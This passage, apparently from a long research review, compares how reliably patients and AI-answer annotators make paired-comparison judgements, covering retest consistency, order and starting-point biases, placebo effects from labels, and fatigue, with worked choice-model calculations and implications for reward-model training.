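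The optometrists may also have agreed partly because they had seen the same numbers before they asked any questions. Every optometrist who saw the 20-year-old or the 44-year-old measured her existing glasses. An autorefractor or retinoscope was used by 59% on the 20-year-old and by 83% on each of the other two patients.

A shared starting point probably isn't the main reason, though. The 59-year-old had brought no glasses for distance, yet the optometrists' results agreed most closely for him, although he was an easy case because he needed almost no correction. Hearing-aid results also suggest this. Nelson and colleagues' listeners always started from their prescription and Yun and colleagues' started at random, but the broad settings were about equally repeatable in both experiments, and a shared starting point was not enough to make hearing-aid settings as repeatable as lenses.

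Letters may also be easier to compare than speech because they stay still while the patient looks from one view to the other. The Glasgow experiments partly support this, since listeners judged gain changes more reliably when the speech samples were longer. But consistency seems to depend more on whether one setting is noticeably better than the others. People tend to be more consistent in restaurant noise, whereas they should be less consistent if a clear, steady stimulus mattered most.

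### The same annotator on the same answer

If that is right, annotators should usually make the same choice again when one AI answer is plainly wrong, but often change it when the choice is a matter of taste. This is hard to check because the same person rarely rates the same output twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out. They found two datasets that allow some checks. In PRISM, people rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100, and in PluriHarms, 100 people used the same scale to rate how harmful requests were.

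The researchers used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The paper reports that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs.

The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. The average difference across all 683 pairs was 23.7 points, which is possible only if the 136 inconsistent pairs differed by nearly 60 points on average. But the 44 inconsistent pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues examined closely differed by an average of only 35 points. The true share of inconsistent pairs may therefore be higher than the reported 20%. The PluriHarms figure has a different weakness. It includes pairs in which one request really was worse than the other, so the two ratings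 should have differed.

The 44 PRISM cases are the closest to a true retest. In each case, an annotator rated the same answer to the same prompt from the same model twice, and the two ratings differed by 15 to 90 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases into four groups based on the topic, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether reasonable criteria might conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference.

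| Label | Cases | Example | One person's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no real opinion | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference: the person forms an opinion on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact: confusion or inattention | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's question | 47, 1 |
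| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a statement about people who lead insurrections | 63, 85 |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers to the same survey questions often changed almost at random over time. He concluded that many had no opinion and answered anyway. An annotator might also think the neutral answer about Kanye West balanced on one day and evasive on another, but this is different from having no opinion, because both judgments are reasonable.

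The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues had already found to be inconsistent. They don't report how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The labels also depend on judgement. The researchers called all 18 cases of small talk non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a reason to prefer one rating to another. But an annotator might rate a greeting 100 one time because nothing is wrong with it and 10 another time because it contains no useful information, which would make the rating a constructed preference. The researchers acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently.

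The other important limit is that these are ratings, not paired comparisons. To rate an answer consistently, people have to remember how they used the scale last time, whereas a comparison puts both options in front of them. The annotator who rated the Kanye West answer 87 and then 54 might still have chosen it over a worse answer both times. Inconsistent ratings don't show how often people would reverse a choice.

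### The same request in different words

Ghafouri and colleagues also used PluriHarms to see whether wording changed people's ratings. They considered three pairs of requests equivalent. For these pairs, 71% of people rated the two requests within 15 points of each other, 12% rated them 16 to 30 points apart, and 17% more than 30. One person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

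Some of these pairs are less closely matched than others. One had a question about the degrees senior Goldman Sachs executives usually hold and a question about where the chief executive went to college. The researchers considered both harmless because the information is public. But an annotator who cares about privacy might object more to the question about one person, so rating the two differently isn't necessarily a mistake.

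In four other pairs, one request was clearly worse, such as a more graphic description of cruelty to a cat. In 8% of cases, people rated the worse request as less harmful by more than 15 points. This is stronger evidence of a problem, because a person with any consistent view of cruelty should rate the worse request as more harmful.

More consistent annotators gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency doesn't simply average out, because less consistent annotators also rate more leniently.

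Part of this pattern may come from the scale. Someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 can't change a rating by 15 points, while someone who uses the middle of the scale easily can. Removing inconsistent annotators could therefore remove people with moderate views along with careless ones. The researchers leave open whether removing them would make a better reward model. They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers couldn't avoid the problem by recruiting people with different traits.

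### Ten people asked again after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a small retest of paired comparisons. Participants compared two answers to each question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Like patients comparing lenses, they were choosing on their own behalf, and they picked the answer they would rather receive.

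Ten of them came back after three days and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They did so in 34 of the 46 comparisons (73.9%) where they had first called that answer "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better".

The 68% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way from chance alone, and the true uncertainty is larger because all the answers came from ten people. The difference between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance. But the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences, which should have made it easier for people to repeat their choices.

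Participants could also answer "about the same". They had picked a winner the first time in all 75 comparisons, so switching to "about the same" counted as inconsistent. Some of the 24 changed answers may therefore reflect a lost preference rather than a reversed one.

### How consistency limits prediction

A 68% retest figure doesn't mean that 32% of the original choices were wrong. Suppose a person has a usual favourite in a pair and picks it with probability *p*. They give the same answer twice if they pick the favourite both times or the other option both times:

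agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

| Chance of picking the usual favourite | Chance of giving the same answer twice |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 100% | 100% |

Retest agreement makes preferences look weaker than they are, because either of the two answers can differ from the person's usual choice. Someone who picks a favourite 70% of the time has a real preference but repeats their answer only 58% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that choosing one option in 75% of contexts is a weak preference that developers can reasonably use for training. Someone with that preference would give the same answer twice only 62.5% of the time.

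Solving the equation for *p* gives p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2. For 68% agreement, *p* is 0.80. The formula gives 0.85 for the strong preferences in the memory study and 0.71 for the slight ones.

This assumes that *p* is the same for every pair, which is unlikely, because some pairs are easy and others are close to a coin toss. If *p* varies, its average can't be more than 0.80. The favourite's lead over the other option is *m* = 2*p* − 1, and agreement is (1 + *m*²) / 2, so 68% agreement means that the average of *m*² is 0.36. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the average lead can't be more than 0.6, which corresponds to an average *p* of 0.80.

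The average *p* also has a lower limit. The lead, *m*, is never more than 1, so *m*² is never larger than *m*, and the average lead must be at least 0.36. That makes the average *p* at least 0.68. It is exactly 0.68 if people are completely certain about 36% of the pairs and toss a coin for the other 64%. They would then agree with themselves on all of the certain pairs and half of the rest, or 68% of all pairs.

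The average *p* also limits how well a reward model can predict people's votes. Even a perfect model can only predict each person's usual favourite, and it will be wrong whenever the person picks the other option. With 68% retest agreement, the maximum accuracy on single votes is somewhere between 68% and 80%. Because the retest was so small, the 80% figure could itself be anywhere from about 69% to 88%.

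*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its model as approaching human consistency. The model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences correctly, compared with 73.9% retest agreement. But retest agreement can understate the highest accuracy a model could reach, because both human answers can depart from the usual favourite, while a perfect model would always predict that favourite. The highest possible accuracy for these pairs is between 73.9% and 84.6%, so the model could improve by anywhere from about 1 to nearly 12 percentage points. If some people switched to "about the same", the limit for pairs with a winner would be higher still.

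The limit is lower for a model that isn't given the annotator's identity. Most reward models learn from many annotators, and such a model can at best predict the answer that most people would choose. Anyone who consistently prefers the other answer will still vote against the prediction. A model can also exceed the limit by predicting something other than preferences. If annotators tend to choose the answer on the left when they are unsure, a model that is given the answers' positions can predict some of their guesses.

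A model can learn what people usually prefer even from noisy votes. If someone picks their favourite 80% of the time and each answer is independent, the majority of three answers will be the favourite 90% of the time, and the majority of five 94%. An eye examination benefits similarly, because the prescription depends on many answers. A developer with only one vote on a pair has to rely on votes on similar pairs instead.

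## How order, starting point and expectation change the answer

Taking the majority of five answers doesn't correct an error that goes the same way each time. The order of the options, the setting where the search starts, and what the person has heard about the options beforehand can each cause this kind of error.

### Comparing a sound with a memory

A listener who hears two sounds in succession has to compare the second with a memory of the first. That memory fades and can also drift in a particular direction.

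In *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception*, Raviv, Lieder and colleagues (2014) had people listen to pairs of tones and say which was higher. One tone in each pair was always 1,000 Hz. For 152 people, the other tone could be higher or lower, and they were right 84.4% of the time when the 1,000 Hz tone came first and 76.2% when it came second. The order effect reversed for another 49 people, for whom the other tone was always higher. They were right 75.5% of the time when the 1,000 Hz tone came first and 83.9% when it came second.

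The researchers suggest that people blend their memory of the first tone with the average of the tones they have heard so far. Blending is reasonable when memory is unreliable, but it shifts only the first tone. Suppose the earlier tones averaged 1,000 Hz, and the memory of the first tone moves halfway towards that average. If a listener hears 1,040 Hz and then 1,000 Hz, they remember the first tone as 1,020 Hz, which halves the difference between the two. In the opposite order, the first tone is already at the average, so the full 40 Hz difference remains.

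When the other tone is always higher, the average rises, say to 1,030 Hz. A first tone of 1,000 Hz now drifts up to 1,015 Hz, closer to the higher tone that follows. A first tone of 1,020 Hz drifts up to 1,025 Hz, away from the 1,000 Hz tone that follows. This makes a close pair easier to judge.

These listeners were judging pitch rather than preference, but any comparison of successive sounds depends on memory. If preferences work the same way, an audiologist can't correct for order by subtracting a fixed amount, because the direction of the effect depends on what the patient has already heard.

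People's answers can also depend on their previous answers. *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning* analyses trials in which listeners had to say which of two intervals contained a target sound. They were right only about half the time. After correctly choosing the second interval, they were right 58.0% of the time if the next target was also in the second interval, but only 37.9% if it was in the first, because they tended to repeat an answer that had worked. After a wrong answer, they tended to switch. These tendencies almost cancelled out, so listeners barely favoured either interval overall. A patient choosing lenses never learns whether an answer was right, but an examiner who says "good" after some answers might have a similar influence.

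A listener may also understand more of a sentence the second time they hear it and credit the hearing aid. Houben and Dreschler showed the text on a screen so that the last sample would not have this advantage. Long samples are hard to remember, and Whitmer and colleagues cite International Telecommunication Union guidance that samples for paired comparison should last no more than 15 to 20 seconds.

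In a hearing-aid clinic, the new setting usually comes second because the patient is already wearing the old one. Whitmer and colleagues used this order in an experiment with a Sherlock Holmes story, after randomising the order in an earlier experiment with short sentences. Listeners called a 12 dB boost to middle or high frequencies "better" more often in the story experiment. The story contained less high-frequency sound than the sentences, so a boost there may have been more useful. The researchers found no such explanation for the middle frequencies. Listeners may have preferred the second sound, but the experiments also differed in several other ways.

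Null pairs, in which the gain doesn't change, could help to settle this. If the wording varies enough for its effects to cancel out, any surplus of "better" over "worse" answers should come from the order.

Optometrists seem not to have measured first-or-second bias directly in refraction. It may be smaller than for sounds, because the letters stay the same and the examiner can flip the cross cylinder back and forth until the patient is sure. But the last pairs in the test are supposed to look equal, so a habit such as always answering "two" could easily affect the answers. The automated program that Otero and colleagues tested showed its two lenses in random order, so such a habit would not always have pushed the prescription in the same direction.

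### Adding order to the choice model

The Bradley-Terry model can include an order effect as an extra term, *g*, which raises the value of whichever option comes first:

- P(A wins when first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(vA − vB + g)))
- P(A wins when second) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(vA − vB − g)))

If people favour the second option, *g* is negative. The table shows what happens when A is worth 0.4 more than B.

| Order effect (*g*) | A wins when first | A wins when second | Average |
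|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| 0.4 | 69.0% | 50.0% | 59.5% |
| 1 | 80.2% | 35.4% | 57.8% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 16.8% | 54.2% |

The usual remedy is to counterbalance by presenting each pair in both orders equally often, or in random order. With a *g* of 0.4, the average across the two orders is less than half a percentage point too low. A strong order effect makes A's lead look smaller than it is, but the average never puts B ahead.

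Researchers can remove even this error by converting each percentage back into a difference in value before averaging. A 69% share corresponds to a difference of 0.8, and a 50% share to a difference of 0. The average of 0.8 and 0 is 0.4, which is the true difference between A and B. Half the gap between 0.8 and 0 is also 0.4, which is *g*.

The same problem arises in hearing tests where the listener has to say which interval contained a signal. According to *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, a listener who favours one interval will score better when the signal is in that interval than an unbiased listener with equally good hearing.

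Without counterbalancing, an order effect can look like a difference in quality. Suppose a developer always shows the new model's answer first. If the two models are equally good and *g* is 0.4, the new one will win about 60% of the votes. By Lee's formula, about 260 votes would usually be enough to make that lead statistically significant. Collecting more votes would make the developer more confident that the new model is better, even though it isn't.

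Counterbalancing makes errors in opposite directions cancel across a group, but those errors may come from different patients, so one patient's result can still be wrong. Suppose 100 patients compare A and B once each, half of them in each order, and the table's second row applies. About 60 will choose A, as they should, but the 50 who hear A second will be as likely to choose B as A. If the search then discards the losing setting, as an elimination tournament does, a patient who wrongly rejected A won't hear it again.

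A fixed order is worse because it can make a search go past the best setting. Suppose an audiologist raises the treble one step at a time and always plays the new setting second. The patient values the sound 0.1 points less at one step above their ideal level, 0.4 points less at two steps and 0.9 points less at three. The patient also favours the second sound by 0.4 points.

| Step | True change in value | Change with the order effect |
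|---|---|---|
| From the ideal level to one step above | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| From one step above to two | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| From two steps above to three | −0.5 | −0.1 |

The first two steps make the sound worse, but the patient will probably call each of them better, so the search tends to stop two steps too high. If the audiologist started with too much treble and worked down, the same bias would tend to leave the treble two steps too low. Randomising the order would remove this steady drift, but a short search could still go wrong if the new setting came second several times in a row by chance.

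### Preferences that survive a reversal

For a single patient, it is safer to ask about each pair in both orders and count a preference only if the patient picks the same option twice. Someone who always picks the second sound will then pick a different option each time, so the audiologist will record no preference.

In *Detection, Speech Recognition, Loudness, and Preference Outcomes* (2021), Folkeard, Van Eeckhoutte and colleagues used a version of this method to test a hearing aid that vibrates the eardrum through a small lens resting on it. Fifteen people wore the aid for an average of six weeks, then compared its full range of pitches, up to about 10,000 Hz, with a setting that had no output above 5,000 Hz. They made the comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and could answer "no preference".

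| The listener's two answers | How the researchers scored them | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Full range both times | Strong preference for full range | 2 |
| Full range once, "no preference" once | Weak preference for full range | 6 |
| "No preference" twice, or a different setting each time | No preference | 6 |
| Narrow range both times | Strong preference for narrow range | 1 |

The settings differed enough that, with the full range, listeners were 25 percentage points better at hearing whether a word ended in a plural "s". Yet only three of the 15 listeners chose the same setting both times.

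Repeating the comparison in reverse order cancels out a habit of choosing whichever option comes first or second, but listeners can still appear to have a preference by luck. If all 15 people had picked at random from the three possible answers, about three would have shown a strong preference, seven a weak one and five none, which is close to what happened. The direction of the preferences is better evidence, because eight of the nine people with a preference favoured the full range, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. So the group probably did lean towards the full range, but we can tell little about any one listener from two questions. Some may also have favoured the full range because they had been wearing it for weeks.

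The choice model shows why reversing the order is useful even though the two answers often conflict. In the earlier example, A is worth 0.4 more than B and *g* is 0.4. If the listener must choose each time, A wins both comparisons 34.5% of the time (0.69 × 0.50), B wins both 15.5% of the time, and the answers conflict in the remaining 50%. When the answers agree, they favor A 69% of the time.

Without any order effect, A would still get 69% of the verdicts. The order effect cancels exactly, because it helps A in one comparison as much as it helps B in the other. A stronger order effect produces more conflicts but doesn't change A's share of the verdicts. If *g* is 2, the answers conflict 78% of the time. An audiologist who gets a conflict can treat it as "no difference" and try a larger step.

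AI judges can also change their verdict when two answers swap places. Reversal suits them well because the second comparison can start with no record of the first, whereas a person may remember it. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* in effect used this rule, recording a tie when an AI judge's two verdicts disagreed. But a strongly biased judge will contradict itself on all but the most uneven pairs, so some of the ties will be between answers that differ in quality.

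Human annotators usually have both answers on the screen, so memory should matter less than it does when people compare sounds. They still have to read one answer first, and De Langis and colleagues found that people often skip the later parts of an answer. Order could therefore affect how carefully they read each answer.

Asking every annotator to judge every pair twice would double the work. It takes less work to place the answers at random, record where each one appeared, and estimate *g* from the whole dataset. An order effect may still determine individual labels, but random placement stops it from favouring one model or one style of answer. The effect then adds noise to the reward model's training data, which is less harmful than a consistent error.

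### Where the search starts

People tend to stop adjusting a hearing aid when it sounds good enough. If a listener is happy with any setting within a 6 dB range, a search that starts below it will probably stop near the bottom, and one that starts above it will probably stop near the top. The two results can differ even if the listener hears well, pays attention and has no order bias.

Keidser, Dillon and Convery tested how strongly the starting setting affects the result (*The effect of the base line response on self-adjustments*, 2008). In the laboratory, 24 people with hearing loss adjusted the bass, treble and overall gain for 12 listening situations, beginning from two settings. They repeated each adjustment five times, starting each time from the setting they had just chosen. The original starting setting biased the results, especially at low pitches and for people whose hearing loss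 was similar at all pitches.

Half of the listeners then compared settings from within the range that people had chosen, judging each pair ten times. Ten of these 12 listeners (83%) could reliably hear the difference between the average settings reached from the two starting points, but only three (25%) reliably preferred one of them. The listeners with a reliable preference were also less influenced by the starting point.

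So for most of these listeners, the starting point determined the choice between settings that they could tell apart but liked about equally. This seems fairly harmless if both settings are suitable, and Keidser and colleagues recommend starting from an appropriate prescription.

The starting point's influence looks less harmless in a field study by Mueller, Hornsby and Weber (2008), *Using Trainable Hearing Aids to Examine Real-World Preferred Gain*. Twenty-two experienced wearers tried hearing aids that learn from how the wearer uses the volume control. They completed two trials of 10 to 14 days each, one with the aids starting 6 dB above the prescribed gain and the other with them starting 6 dB below it.

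The starting levels were 12 dB apart, and the levels people ended with were still about 9 dB apart. Most of the analysis covers only 12 of the 22 people, because the others may have reached the limits of the volume range.

When the wearers started from the higher level, they settled on a level well above the one they chose after starting lower, but they were less satisfied with the loudness. This is hard to explain if they were simply happy with a wide range of levels. They may have become used to the louder sound, or they may have assumed the audiologist's setting was correct and made only small changes to it.

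One of the study's authors later discussed a similar question on AudiologyOnline, a trade website. People who had worn low-gain hearing aids for years were given aids set to the prescription. They could train these aids up or down by as much as 16 dB, but ended up only about 2 dB below the prescription and 7 to 8 dB above their old level. They may have liked the prescription, or hardly trained the aids at all. The author accepts that the starting point can influence training but, based on the aids' usage logs, thinks it explains little of this result. A second trial with a different starting point would be more convincing than the logs.

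Searching from two starting points is also the best check for an individual patient, though it takes twice as long. If the searches meet, the patient probably has a definite favourite. If they end far apart, the gap roughly shows how wide a range the patient will accept, and the audiologist can choose within it on other grounds, such as speech understanding.

Optometrists accept that the starting point of an eye examination influences the result, and they start where the likely error is easier to detect. They first fog the eye by adding too much plus power, so a patient who stops a little early ends up with slightly too much plus, which the letter chart can reveal. Starting from the other side could leave too much minus power, which a young patient's eye would hide by focusing harder.

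Annotators also have a starting point if an AI model fills in a suggested answer before they begin. Accepting the suggestion takes less effort than changing it. Suppose annotators accept it without much thought for 30% of pairs and choose A for 60% of the rest. They will choose A for 72% of pairs when the model suggests A, but only 42% when it suggests B. A developer who always shows the model's real suggestion would see only one of these figures and could mistake it for the annotators' own opinion.

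The developer could measure a suggestion's influence by varying the starting point, as Mueller and colleagues did. If the developer randomly suggests A to some annotators and B to others, the 30-point gap between the groups shows how often they accept the suggestion without question. A third group would show what people choose with no suggestion. Because suggestions can influence annotators, their agreement with an AI judge is weak evidence that the judge is right if they saw its verdict first.

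### Identical hearing aids, different descriptions

People can prefer one of two identical options because they expect it to be better. *The placebo effect and the influence of participant expectation* (2011) describes an experiment in which 20 experienced hearing-aid wearers thought they were comparing "new" and "conventional" technology. The two hearing aids performed identically and had the same settings. Fifteen people preferred the "new" one, and the other five had no preference.

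Participants also rated the "new" hearing aid's sound quality higher, at 9.1 compared with 8.4. They did slightly better with it on a speech test, 62.3% compared with 60.7%, although that difference could easily be due to chance. In a repeat of the experiment with 16 people, 75% again preferred the "new" aid, and the difference on the speech test, 70.9% compared with 66.8%, was statistically significant. So expectation may affect how hard people listen as well as what they say they like.

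The description in those experiments was a single word. Wu, Dorfler and colleagues (2024), in *Would a comprehensive hearing aid fitting process lead to placebo effects*, tested whether a long, careful fitting would have the same influence. They told 30 experienced wearers (average age 68) that the study compared two ways of fitting hearing aids.

The comprehensive fitting took 45 minutes to an hour. The audiologist asked about the participant's needs, ran several hearing tests, measured the sound in the ear canal, and adjusted the aids until the participant was satisfied. The simple fitting took about five minutes. The audiologist entered the audiogram into a computer and clicked on the standard setting while the participant watched.

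Both fittings were fake. The audiologist programmed a decoy pair of hearing aids, then swapped them for another pair while the participant took a break. Participants wore this second pair for three weeks after each fitting, with the same settings both times. The order of the fittings was random. Ear canal measurements afterwards confirmed that the sound was about the same in both periods. Participants wore the aids for about ten hours a day in each period.

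The long fitting didn't lead to better results on the main questionnaire, two others or the 1,235 short surveys people completed on their phones during the day. But when the researchers asked which hearing aids had performed better, 22 of the 30 people chose one. Their average certainty was about 7 out of 10, and they gave reasons such as "The first fitting sounded clearer".

| | "New" or "conventional" aid (2011) | Comprehensive or simple fitting |
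|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20 | 30 |
| Had a preference | 15 (75%) | 22 (73%) |
| Preferred the option that sounded more impressive | 15 | 14 |
| Preferred the other option | 0 | 8 |

The share of people who named a favourite was almost the same in both experiments, but the label changed which option they favoured. When one aid was labelled "new", everyone who had a preference chose it. After the two fittings, preferences split 14 to 8, not significantly different from an even split. Order made little difference, with 12 people preferring the first fitting and 10 the second. Wu and colleagues had excluded people who had never worn hearing aids, because an earlier study suggested that such people tend to prefer whichever pair they wore most recently.

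The researchers count all 22 people with a preference as influenced by placebo effects. That may be too broad. Someone who went to a noisy wedding in one period and stayed at home in the other could honestly remember hearing better in one than in the other. The trial was in effect a six-week null pair. In the Glasgow experiments, people reported a difference in 6% to 16% of null pairs, but they had only a few seconds of speech to compare. Six weeks of daily life provide far more differences to notice and attribute to the hearing aids.

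There are several likely reasons why the label influenced people more than the fitting did. Calling one aid "new" indicated which was supposed to be better, whereas participants in the later trial had to infer that a longer fitting should give a better result. The researchers had described the simple fitting as more cost-effective and concise, which may not have sounded like a drawback. Wu and colleagues point out that the same audiologist did both fittings, so one may not have seemed more expert than the other. Each visit also included a lot of other testing, which could have hidden the difference in length. They add that the aids people wore in daily life gave less gain than the usual prescription, which may have left them less satisfied regardless of the fitting.

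Time could also matter, because participants in the 2011 experiment gave their opinions in a single session, before they could revise their first impressions through daily use. But time is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier field trial in which people reported better results in daily life with aids labelled "digital" than with aids labelled "conventional", although all the aids were digital.

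The sample is also too small to rule out a real effect of the fitting. Of 22 people, 14 preferred the comprehensive fitting, so the true share could be anywhere from about 41% to 83%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the time and effort an audiologist spends are unlikely to bias results, at least in research. Their questionnaires support this conclusion better than the preferences do. The researchers also caution that patients who pay for a fitting might react differently.

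In one experiment, 40 people had two hearing-aid fittings, one in which they helped make the decisions and one in which they stayed passive. The two pairs of aids were identical and had the same settings, but 34 people preferred one of them. They also reported more benefit from the pair they preferred, as one would expect if people answer similar questions the same way. A researcher who saw only those ratings might conclude that each person had found the better hearing aid.

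The standard remedy is blinding, which means hiding which option is which. It works best when the examiner doesn't know either, because an examiner can give hints without meaning to. In the test of the eardrum hearing aid, the listeners didn't know which setting they were hearing, but the tester switched between the two by hand.

Blinding is easier with lenses. *Quality of eyeglass prescriptions from a low-cost wavefront autorefractor*, a field study of 708 people in rural India, compared each person's prescription from an ordinary refraction with one from a cheap automatic instrument. A database randomly labelled the two prescriptions A and B. An examiner who had not taken part in either measurement showed them in random order, then asked whether the person preferred A, B or neither. This procedure guards against both order effects and expectation.

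An audiologist who is fine-tuning a hearing aid can't easily be blind to their own adjustments, but they can include an occasional null pair. Telling the patient beforehand that some pairs may be identical avoids deception and makes "no difference" an easier answer to give. Expectation can be welcome in a clinic, since a patient who trusts a hearing aid may get more out of it, but it becomes a problem when the audiologist wants to know which of two settings is better.

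A company's or model's name could influence judgements of AI answers in the same way as the word "new". Arena guards against this by hiding names, but regular users may still recognise a model from its style, in which case the vote isn't blind. Developers could measure a name's effect by copying the hearing-aid experiment. They would show people pairs of equally good answers, attach two models' names at random, and count how often each name wins. Outside such tests, people nearly always know which model they are using, so their satisfaction may partly reflect its reputation, which a blind vote can't predict.

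## How many questions people can answer before they tire

Reversing the order, adding null pairs and searching from a second starting point all make answers easier to trust, but they also lengthen the session. If the extra questions tire the patient, they may do more harm than good. People use "fatigue" for three different problems, which show up differently in the data.

| Problem | Sign in the data | Other possible causes |
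|---|---|---|
| Tiredness makes answers noisier | Late in the session, people repeat fewer of their choices | The later pairs are harder |
| Boredom makes people answer by habit | The order effect grows, or the same answer comes up in longer runs | The right answers happen to fall on one side |
| People drop out | Answers are missing | Unclear instructions, or no noticeable difference |

Boredom can pass for reliability, because someone who always says "two" will repeat every answer unless the examiner reverses the pairs.

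Tiredness can make people's choices less consistent, while practice can make them more consistent. *Valuing informal carers' quality of life using best-worst scaling*, a Finnish survey, tested for both effects by comparing the consistency of the first four of eight choices with that of the last four. If both effects occur at once, they can cancel out.

A test for fatigue needs early and late questions of similar difficulty, which a clinical search doesn't provide. In an eye examination, the last pairs are meant to look equal, so patients will hesitate and contradict themselves near the end even if they aren't tired.

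### Long sessions with patients

People can keep answering questions for an hour. In *Hearing aid evaluation procedure for the Quattro hearing aid*, Shields had 12 experienced wearers compare an aid's four settings for four listening situations, which took them 60 to 70 minutes. Shields considered the method repeatable and efficient enough for clinical use. But finishing doesn't show that the wearers' last answers were as good as their first.

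The noise-reduction experiment by Houben and colleagues was longer. A session took about an hour and a half, with 20 practice comparisons, 180 real ones, and no pause between the test and the retest. Two other people quit early, but they said they couldn't hear any difference between the sounds, so a shorter session would not have helped them. The researchers propose a version for clinics that would take 5 to 10 minutes.

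Far more people gave up in an online study in Denmark. In *Value Propositions of Public Adult Hearing Rehabilitation in Denmark*, Lund, Ordoñez and colleagues (2023) invited about 800 hearing-aid wearers to make 210 comparisons. The options were 21 written statements about what matters in hearing care, such as a thorough hearing test or being in the same room as the practitioner. Of the 395 who logged in, only 173 (44%) finished. A few of the others contacted the researchers, who learned that some people had found the task overwhelming and the instructions unclear.

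Not everyone who finished gave useful answers. Judged by their number of circular triads, 148 of the 173 did better than chance, while the other 25 gave 210 answers each that looked much like guesses. Only 66 passed a stricter test, which allowed up to 30% of the maximum number of circular triads. With 21 options the maximum is 385, so the limit was about 115, compared with an average of about 333 for random answers.

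Boredom may explain some of this, but the statements were also hard to choose between, since the researchers had picked all of them for being valuable to patients. Lund and colleagues put the questions in a different random order for each person, which is useful whatever the cause because it keeps the same few pairs from always coming last, when people are most tired.

Another precaution is to split the work across sessions. *Diffraction perception in L-shaped rooms using virtual reality*, a listening experiment with paired comparisons, used two sessions of 30 to 45 minutes to reduce fatigue. Splitting requires little more than a second appointment, but the experiment doesn't show how much worse one long session would have been.

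*Evaluation of Critical Flicker-Fusion Frequency Measurement Methods* comes closer to measuring tiredness directly. It measured the rate at which a flickering light begins to look steady. In a test that took about 24 minutes, that rate was on average 0.8 Hz lower in the last ten runs than in the first ten, a difference that was barely statistically significant. A six-minute version showed little or no sign of fatigue. The drop in the longer test might partly come from eyes adapting to the flicker.

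An ordinary refraction takes around ten minutes, much less than the 24-minute test. Patients also seem to get quicker with practice. In *Repeatability of Aberrometry-Based Automated Subjective Refraction in Healthy and Keratoconus Subjects*, the time fell over three sessions, for healthy people and for those with keratoconus, while the prescriptions didn't change significantly. Optometrists seem to have published little or nothing on whether answers get worse within a single examination.

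Old age and poor health don't always make people's answers less consistent. In *Using a Factorial Survey to Estimate the Relative Importance of Well-Being Dimensions*, older people in Flanders rated a series of short descriptions of well-being. The oldest took longer but were no less consistent. People with long-term health problems were less consistent in only one round of the survey. Answers became steadier after the first description and stayed that way, even among the oldest people and those with impairments. Mathebula and Rubin do note, however, that a patient's general health can affect refraction.

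The common belief that patients give worse answers as a session goes on therefore rests mostly on experience and common sense rather than measurement, though it may well be true of long sessions.

### Early and late answers in surveys

Economists and health researchers have more data because they often ask people to make a series of choices between imaginary options. Hess, Hensher and Daly's *Not bored yet* describes some unease about the length of these surveys, which in some fields commonly have up to 20 questions. The three researchers looked for signs of fatigue in five datasets and found none, according to *How Much Credence Does It Take?*, a Swedish study of beef buyers that asked 22 questions.

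Other results are similar. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, a statistical model correctly predicted 70.1% of people's early choices, 69.6% of their middle choices and 69.1% of their late ones. Sawtooth Software's *Respondent Fatigue in Choice-Based Conjoint* (2024) describes three 32-question studies that measured fatigue using people's own reports, trap questions and how well a model fitted the answers. People did tire, but this had little practical effect. Sawtooth sells software for such surveys, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the independent work agrees with it.

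One survey's results did get worse after the first few questions. *An exploration of the non-iterative time trade-off method to value health states* divided 12 questions into three groups of four. People should never value a worse state of health more highly than a better one. In one version of the survey, the estimated values followed this rule for the first four questions but broke it for the middle and last four. A fair number of people also chose the same side every time, which might reflect boredom or a firm refusal to trade years of life for better health.

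Answers that change during a session aren't always getting worse. In *Balancing the rota*, a survey of nurses about shift patterns, objections to losing whole weekends grew stronger over 12 questions, while views on pay and night work hardly changed. The researchers couldn't tell whether the nurses were getting tired and concentrating on one feature or working out what they cared about most.

People can also answer inconsistently without being tired. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, participants gave the same answer to a repeated question only 57.9% of the time. The share who chose neither option rose from 3.9% to 7.9%, so some may have been losing interest. But a single repeated question can't separate fatigue from ordinary noise. That would require another question asked twice in close succession near the start.

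Together these surveys suggest that most people can answer 20 or 30 questions without their answers getting much worse. They provide little evidence about whether people can manage the 105 pairs in a hearing-aid round robin, let alone 420 judgements. When some people give up partway, the later answers can also look better than they would have if everyone had finished.

### When extra questions stop helping

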